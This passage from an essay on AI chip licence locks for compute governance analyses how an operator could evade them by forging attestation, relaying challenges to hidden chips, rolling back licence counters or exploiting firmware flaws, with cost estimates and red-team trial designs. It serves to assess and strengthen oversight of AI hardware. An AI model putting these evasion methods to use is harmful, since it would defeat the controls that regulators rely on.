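10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

A chip that burned one of 100 spare fuses for each licence would then run out of fuses in about 290 days. With three unused licences per chip, each licence would have to last less than 18 hours.

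The authority needs replies from before the revocation to know *s*. If it has issued *n* licences for a chip and the chip has proved that it opened *m* of them, *s* is at most *n* − *m*. A chip that had received 40 licences and never sent any proof might have all 40 left, enough for 272 days of work, but only if it had done no work so far. The authority's ledger therefore gives an upper limit on the work a chip can do in its whole life, even if the chip never replies, and earlier replies narrow down how much of that work remains.

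### How a nonce reduces the stockpile

When each licence has to match a nonce from the chip, *s* depends on when the chip generates its next nonce. If it does so only once its allowance has run out, the operator can have either a running licence or a signed one waiting to start, but not both, so *s* = 0. If the chip generates the nonce early, to avoid a pause in its work, the operator can have both, and *s* = 1.

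For Petrie's embedded security blocks, *s* would again be 0 if each block capped its allowance at *L* and the operator couldn't save a signed licence for later. The calculation also assumes that each nonce identifies its chip, so that a friendly firm can't obtain licences for that chip.

With or without nonces, the limit applies to the amount of work, not the date by which it must end. The enclosure that Petrie and Aarne propose includes accurate timekeeping, so licences could end on a fixed date. If every licence issued before 1 March ended on 8 March, the authority would know that no chip with a working lock could run after that day.

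### If some of the locks fail

The limit applies only to chips whose locks work. If the operator defeated the lock on 1% of its chips, 100 chips could keep working indefinitely. After 680 days, they would have done 68,000 chip-days of work, as much as all 10,000 chips could do on their last licences. If the operator found a flaw that opened every lock, the whole cluster could do that much every 6.8 days, with no sign of it in the authority's ledger.

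One way to find failed locks is to test a random sample of revoked chips by trying to run them without a licence. With 1% of locks broken, a sample of 300 chips would include at least one of them about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves, and would miss any that the operator had hidden.

For the silent chips, the verifier needs evidence that doesn't pass through the chip, such as power readings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a GPU with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable without cutting it. The recordings cover 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a trained model). A monitor learns the current pattern of the declared work and raises an alarm when the readings don't match, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. For a revoked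 chip that is still switched on, the declared work would be idling.

The result depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the GPU was idling as declared, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training while raising no alarm during the declared work. So a verifier would want to record an idle chip under its own supervision, before the operator had anything to hide.

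Someone has to attack the locks to find out whether they can withstand an operator with time and money. An authority could give an independent team a few hundred licensed chips, a realistic budget and several months, and see how many chips the team could keep running after their licences expired. The authority could then judge how far to rely on the locks from the cost of each success and whether the same method worked cheaply on the next chip.

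## Does possession of the machine defeat its root of trust?

The operator could attack the locks as an independent team would, with more time and more chips to practise on. It can open a server at night, send a board to a laboratory, and ruin a few chips while learning how to open the rest. Supporters of licence locks think that good hardware can withstand this, or at least make an attack cost more than the computing is worth. Sceptics think that whoever holds the machine will eventually control the keys and code that every remote check relies on.

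People who debate this question often confuse two attacks. To send a false report that chip 4,217 is locked, the operator needs the chip's signing key or another device that the verifier will mistake for the chip. Running the chip without a licence requires defeating the lock.

An operator can't unlock the chip with a copied key, or learn the key by defeating the lock. But an operator that has defeated the lock may not need the key if the chip's security processor still works and correctly reports that it holds no licence.

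| Design | To fake a report that the chip is off or locked | To run a revoked chip |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring licences in firmware | Copy the chip's private key | Bypass the licence check, or reuse an old licence |
| Thousands of small locks in the silicon | Nothing to forge, because the locks sign no reports | Alter most of the locks on each chip, or find a flaw they share |
| One lock in a sealed casing | Reach the key before the casing erases it | Reach the circuits before the casing disables them |
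| Timing and memory tests | Have another device answer | No lock to defeat |
| Power-off under seals and meters | Falsify the instruments | Restore power without disturbing the seals |

Only the attacks in the last column give the operator any computing power. A forged report is most useful to an operator that has already defeated the lock and wants to keep inspectors away.

With firmware licences, forged proofs of use could also let the operator stockpile licences before a revocation. The authority can limit this without trusting the chip. Petrie's example licence lasts at least 6.8 days at 1.7 GHz, so the authority never needs to issue more than one per chip in that time. The operator could then stockpile only the licensed use that its chips hadn't consumed. A chip that had been idle for a fifth of a year would have 73 days of use in reserve.

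### Three attacks on related hardware

Three results published since October 2025 bear on these questions:

- **TEE.fail, October 2025.** With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *Poster*, obtained the key behind an Intel processor's attestation, so a valid report no longer proved that the processor's protected mode was in use.
- **The AMD root seed, May 2026.** With administrator control of a server and the ability to rewrite its firmware, but no special equipment, Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the secret from which an AMD processor derives its signing keys, so a report no longer proved which firmware the processor was running.
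- **Replay-protected counters, November 2026.** With physical access to PCs and low-cost hardware, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, restored old stored data despite counters meant to prevent this, so a limit on the number of PIN guesses no longer held.

These attacks affected server processors and the flash memory in PCs. None of them unlocked a licensed AI chip or extracted a key from a GPU. A GPU may also be harder to attack. According to Gu and colleagues, opening a modern GPU's package to probe its connections is difficult and likely to destroy the silicon.

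The results still make it riskier to rely on physical attacks being expensive. According to Chuang and colleagues, earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at around $170,000. They cut that cost by a factor of more than 170, using second-hand parts and simple tools that a hobbyist could handle. The attacked machines also had Intel's highest trust rating, so a verifier that accepted only fully updated machines would have accepted the forged reports.

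The AMD result undermines a defence that a licence scheme would need. AMD wanted to prevent an attacker who had broken old firmware from forging reports for newer versions. In outline, the processor starts from a secret seed and hashes it repeatedly, and firmware version *v* receives the value after 255 − *v* hashes:

- Version 13 receives the value after 242 hashes.
- Version 12 receives the value after 243 hashes.

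Someone who has broken version 12 can hash its value to get version 11's, but can't reverse the hash to get version 13's. Anyone with the seed can compute the values for every version.

If an accelerator had the same weakness, the authority could no longer respond to a flaw in version 12 by refusing licences until the chip attested to a repaired version 13, because the operator would keep running version 12 and sign reports claiming to run version 13. NVIDIA's attestation key also depends on measurements of the firmware, but it still starts from a secret in the chip's fuses, so keeping that value secret matters just as much.

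Shen and Qin claim their result only for EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with this protected mode. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. A cautious verifier could stop accepting reports from Milan chips, but an authority that stopped accepting reports from a generation of accelerators would lose its evidence about every chip in that generation.

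### A genuine report from someone else's GPU

TEE.fail did affect AI hardware in one respect. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation while running their workload with no protection, by presenting an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. According to a repost of a news article, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, this was possible because NVIDIA's reports weren't tied to the particular virtual machine that used the GPU.

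A report borrowed from another GPU wouldn't fool a verifier that asked for chip 4,217, since the other GPU would sign with a different key. But the verifier may also need to know where chip 4,217 is. The operator could move the chip to a hidden building, where it keeps running on stored licences, and leave a dead board in the rack that the authority's power meter covers. When a challenge arrives, the operator would forward it to the hidden building and return the chip's answer. The verifier would receive a genuine signature from chip 4,217 and an accurate low power reading from the rack, and wrongly conclude that both describe the same machine.

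To combine the two kinds of evidence, the verifier needs something that ties the GPU to its server and the server to a place. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's protected mode can't operate without a protected virtual machine on the server's Intel or AMD processor. Intel (2026) documents a procedure that attests such a virtual machine together with its H100 or B200 GPUs. But putting two reports in one message doesn't show that they come from one machine. To show that, the server and the GPU would each have to sign the other's identity together with the same nonce.

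Even that would be only as secure as the server's key. The GPU can identify the server it is plugged into only from the data that arrives over its connection. An operator that had copied the server's key could use it beside the GPU in the hidden building, and both signatures would be valid. A numbered seal across the server's casing doesn't have this weakness, but someone has to inspect it in person.

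The timing test by Ivanov and colleagues has a similar problem. If an operator could forge the attestation of the enclave that holds the clock, it could run the clock program unprotected and report any times it liked.

### Using the same licence twice

Under Petrie's firmware scheme, an operator that could roll back the chip's record of used licences could run the chip indefinitely on a single licence. Running for a year on a 6.8-day licence would mean using it about 54 times. Across 10,000 chips, the operator would get 3.65 million chip-days from licences that the authority had counted as 68,000 chip-days. The closing licence described earlier would also fail, because the operator could restore the memory to its state before the chip opened that licence.

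All the Intel PCs that Werling and colleagues tested, and the AMD PCs that used replay-protected counters, resisted the simplest attempt to restore old data, but two AMD desktops without such counters didn't. Buyers usually can't find out in advance which memory chip a computer contains or whether it uses the counters. This makes Petrie's inference from NVIDIA's product brief less secure, since a reader can learn little from the words "rollback protection" about how strong the protection is.

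None of the suppliers has committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Microsoft agreed to raise its recommended minimum PIN length from four digits to six, which slows guessing but leaves the counters as they are. Shorter licences might similarly make cheating harder on chips without fixing the flaw. If every reuse required a restart, an operator reusing one-hour licences would have to restart its chips every hour, which would badly disrupt a large training run. Honest operators wouldn't have to restart, but would need a steady supply of new licences.

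A better remedy is to avoid keeping the record in a separate memory chip. Fuses inside the accelerator's package would be harder to reach, but this research didn't test them. Petrie's designs based on random nonces don't need the record at all. Avoiding a separate chip also has a practical benefit. When the memory chip in one test laptop failed, the processor wouldn't accept a replacement, and the manufacturer could offer only a new main board. An honest customer might similarly lose an expensive accelerator because a cheap memory chip failed.

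### What the vendors promise

AMD and Intel don't regard TEE.fail as a failure of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for its protected mode. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent families of Xeon server processors as affected and doesn't change the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update can't fix the problem on current processors.

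This position makes sense for the customers the vendors had in mind. A bank that rents a server from a cloud company wants protection from the company's software and administrators, and relies on the company's guards to keep strangers away from the hardware. Guards don't protect the hardware from a revoked operator, because the operator employs them.

NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes an attacker who rewrites the GPU's firmware, intercepts its traffic or removes it from the server, but not one who opens the chip package. It also excludes attacks on availability, since a host can always switch a machine off. So NVIDIA doesn't promise that a GPU will keep working, or that it will stop when a third party wants it to. An authority that wants a lock to survive physical attack would have to put that in the specification and pay for it.

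Better protection is possible, since Intel's earlier protected mode for consumer processors resisted attacks like TEE.fail, as Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor*. Intel discontinued that mode, partly for performance reasons. Chuang and colleagues say the server version changed the design to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Customers who trusted their data centre had little reason to object to the weaker protection.

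### Vouching for the building

Because the vendors rely on the data centre for physical security, most defences proposed after TEE.fail are meant to prove that a machine is in a physically secure data centre.

The simplest defence is a list of approved machines. The verifier accepts reports only from processors known to be in secure places, so a key stolen from a second-hand server is useless. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, every affected blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could join or added restrictions afterwards.

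For the 10,000 revoked chips, the list would consist of the operator's own machines, none of which are secure from the operator. The list still helps because the operator has to attack each listed machine and can't use one stolen key to answer for all of them.

Proof of Cloud is a registry of machines and their locations. As Sakurai describes it, several independent organisations run the registry and add a machine only after a majority vote. The plan has three levels: human witnesses who check that a machine is where its provider says, a cryptographic link between the machine and the data centre, and continuous monitoring. The forum post reports that only the first level is in operation, and that checking processors one by one doesn't scale.

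Witnessing might scale well enough for a single large operator. If a witness needed 10 minutes per server, and each server held eight chips, as in the machine that Gu and colleagues tested, 10,000 chips would take about 208 hours. At the same rate, the world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips would take more than 200 years of full-time work. The greater difficulty is that a witness can confirm only where a server was on the day of the visit. An operator that owns the building can open the server the next morning. Continuous monitoring would address this, but the witnesses would then do much the same job as the inspectors and cameras in the draft treaty.

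Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues developed the method behind the second level in *Proof of Cloud* (2025). It compares the processor's attestation with a report from a separate security chip in the same server. The cloud provider has issued a certificate for that chip. If the two sets of measurements don't match, the verifier knows that someone has combined reports from different machines. The method assumes that the data centre is a disinterested third party that won't tamper with its own hardware, because a scandal would harm it more than tampering could benefit it.

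That assumption fails when the data centre belongs to the company whose chips the authority has revoked. It may hold if the company only rents space. A large hosting firm with thousands of other customers has little reason to help one tenant cheat, and could certify the servers, lock the cages and report any visit by the tenant's staff. The authority could therefore make independent hosting a condition of the original licence. This wouldn't help in a dispute between governments, since a government could order the hosting firm to help it cheat and keep quiet.

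In Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor (September 2026), an organisation signs a certificate for the permanent identity number of each processor it manages. A verifier first checks the usual attestation, then compares the attestation's processor number with the one in the certificate. The vendor's own certificates tie each signing key to the processor it came from, so someone who steals a key can't use it to impersonate a different machine. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds, and the organisation can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the vendor.

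The design's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. If the operator issued the certificates, it would be vouching for itself. The authority could instead issue them after inspecting each server, and withdraw a server's certificate if its seals were later broken. Each stolen key would then work for only one machine, but the certificates wouldn't prevent the theft. The prototype also covers only processors, so someone would have to extend it to GPUs.

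Intel has proposed a similar owner-signed certificate for its processors, and AMD lets cloud companies sign reports with a key that identifies the company. Both help a customer who trusts the owner, but neither gives the authority evidence independent of the operator.

### Which breaks spread

The damage from a stolen key depends on which reports the verifier accepts. If it accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, one stolen key is enough to forge reports for every server in the building. If it accepts only reports tied to listed machines, the key can be used to forge reports for just one server.

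An accelerator's own key should fall into the second group, because each GPU has a different key and the verifier asks for chips by name. But a government might not need to steal keys one at a time. The forum post suggests that Intel and AMD retain the root keys of the processors they sell and that a government could compel the companies to hand them over, though it calls the idea speculative.

The AMD result doesn't fit neatly into either group. Each processor has its own seed, so the attacker has to repeat the attack on every machine. But the attack uses only software, so an administrator could presumably automate most of the work. Having to repeat an attack is a real obstacle only if each repetition requires skilled labour or scarce equipment, or has a good chance of ruining the chip.

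To defeat the lock physically, an operator has to repeat the attack on every chip, whereas a firmware flaw or stolen signing key can be used on many chips at almost no extra cost. Reusing old licences falls in between, because it would probably mean installing a small device in every machine, which is tedious but cheap.

### A cost estimate for 10,000 chips

The forum post puts TEE.fail at about $1,000 of equipment and 15 minutes per key. The estimates below also assume that:

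- eight chips share a server, so the operator has 1,250 servers, and one key per server is enough
- shutting down, opening and restoring a server takes another hour, and a technician costs $100 an hour
- a laboratory attack on a chip's lock, once someone has developed it, costs $5,000 per attempt and ruins half the chips
- finding a firmware flaw that opens every lock takes ten specialists a year, at $500,000 each.

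If one processor's key works for every machine, the operator pays about $1,000 for the equipment. If it needs a key from every server, the labour comes to:

1,250 × 1.25 hours × $100 ≈ $156,000

Five technicians, each with their own equipment, would finish in about eight weeks for a total of about $161,000.

| Attack | Repeated for each | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor key, accepted for any machine | Nothing | $1,000 | False server reports |
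| A processor key from each listed server | Server | $161,000 | False server reports |
| Laboratory attack on a single lock | Chip | $50 million | 5,000 working chips |
| Laboratory attack on 10,000 small locks per chip | Chip | $50 million | Probably no working chips |
| Firmware flaw shared by all chips | Nothing | $5 million | 10,000 working chips |

The first two rows use a published price, but they cover only the server processor's reports. Nobody seems to have published a price for extracting an H100's signing key or for defeating a licence lock, so the other rows use invented figures. The fourth row uses the earlier survival rate of one chip in 22,000.

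Even so, the table shows that a list of approved machines raises the cost of false reports 161-fold, but only to about $16 per chip. The list also requires a technician to open a server on 1,250 occasions, and a camera, a broken seal or a whistleblower could reveal any of them.

Whether the locks are worth breaking depends on the price of another chip. At the $30,000 assumed earlier, buying 5,000 replacements would cost $150 million, three times as much as unlocking 5,000 chips in the laboratory. The operator loses little if it ruins a revoked chip, which is useless to it unless unlocked or sold. An operator under sanctions may be unable to buy replacements at any normal price, so it might pay far more than $30,000 to unlock a chip.

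Exploiting the firmware flaw is the cheapest way to get working chips, at $500 each. On these figures, an authority would gain more from removing weaknesses that chips share than from making each chip slightly harder to open.

### A result that would settle the question

An attack on a lock is worth repeating if

*a* ÷ *p* < *V*

where *a* is the cost of one attempt, *p* is the chance that it leaves a working, unlocked chip, and *V* is what such a chip is worth to the operator. A red team, hired to attack the lock as an operator would, could measure *a* and *p* on production chips.

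Suppose the team kept 100 chips running for a month without licences, spent less than $30,000 per working chip, including the cost of any it ruined, and spent less on the hundredth than on the first. The sceptics would then be right about that design, because an operator could do the same. If the team could also make those chips report that they were locked, without leaving marks that an inspector would notice, the verifier could no longer count the chips' replies as evidence.

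A failed attempt is harder to interpret. With *a* = $5,000 and *V* = $30,000, the attack stops being worthwhile once *p* falls below 1/6. If the true chance were 1/6, the team would fail 17 times in a row with a probability of only:

(5/6)¹⁷ ≈ 0.045

So 17 straight failures would be fairly good evidence that this attack doesn't pay. Cheaper attacks need much larger trials. If an attempt cost only $50, *p* would have to be below 1/600, and the team would need about 1,800 straight failures for similar confidence. The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but a team learns from its failures, so the trial should continue until the team's methods stop improving.

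A failure would also show only that the methods the team tried did not work with the tools it could afford at the time. TEE.fail did for under $1,000 what others had already done for $170,000. The authority would have to repeat the trial every year or two for as long as the chips remained useful, and give each new team the previous team's notes.
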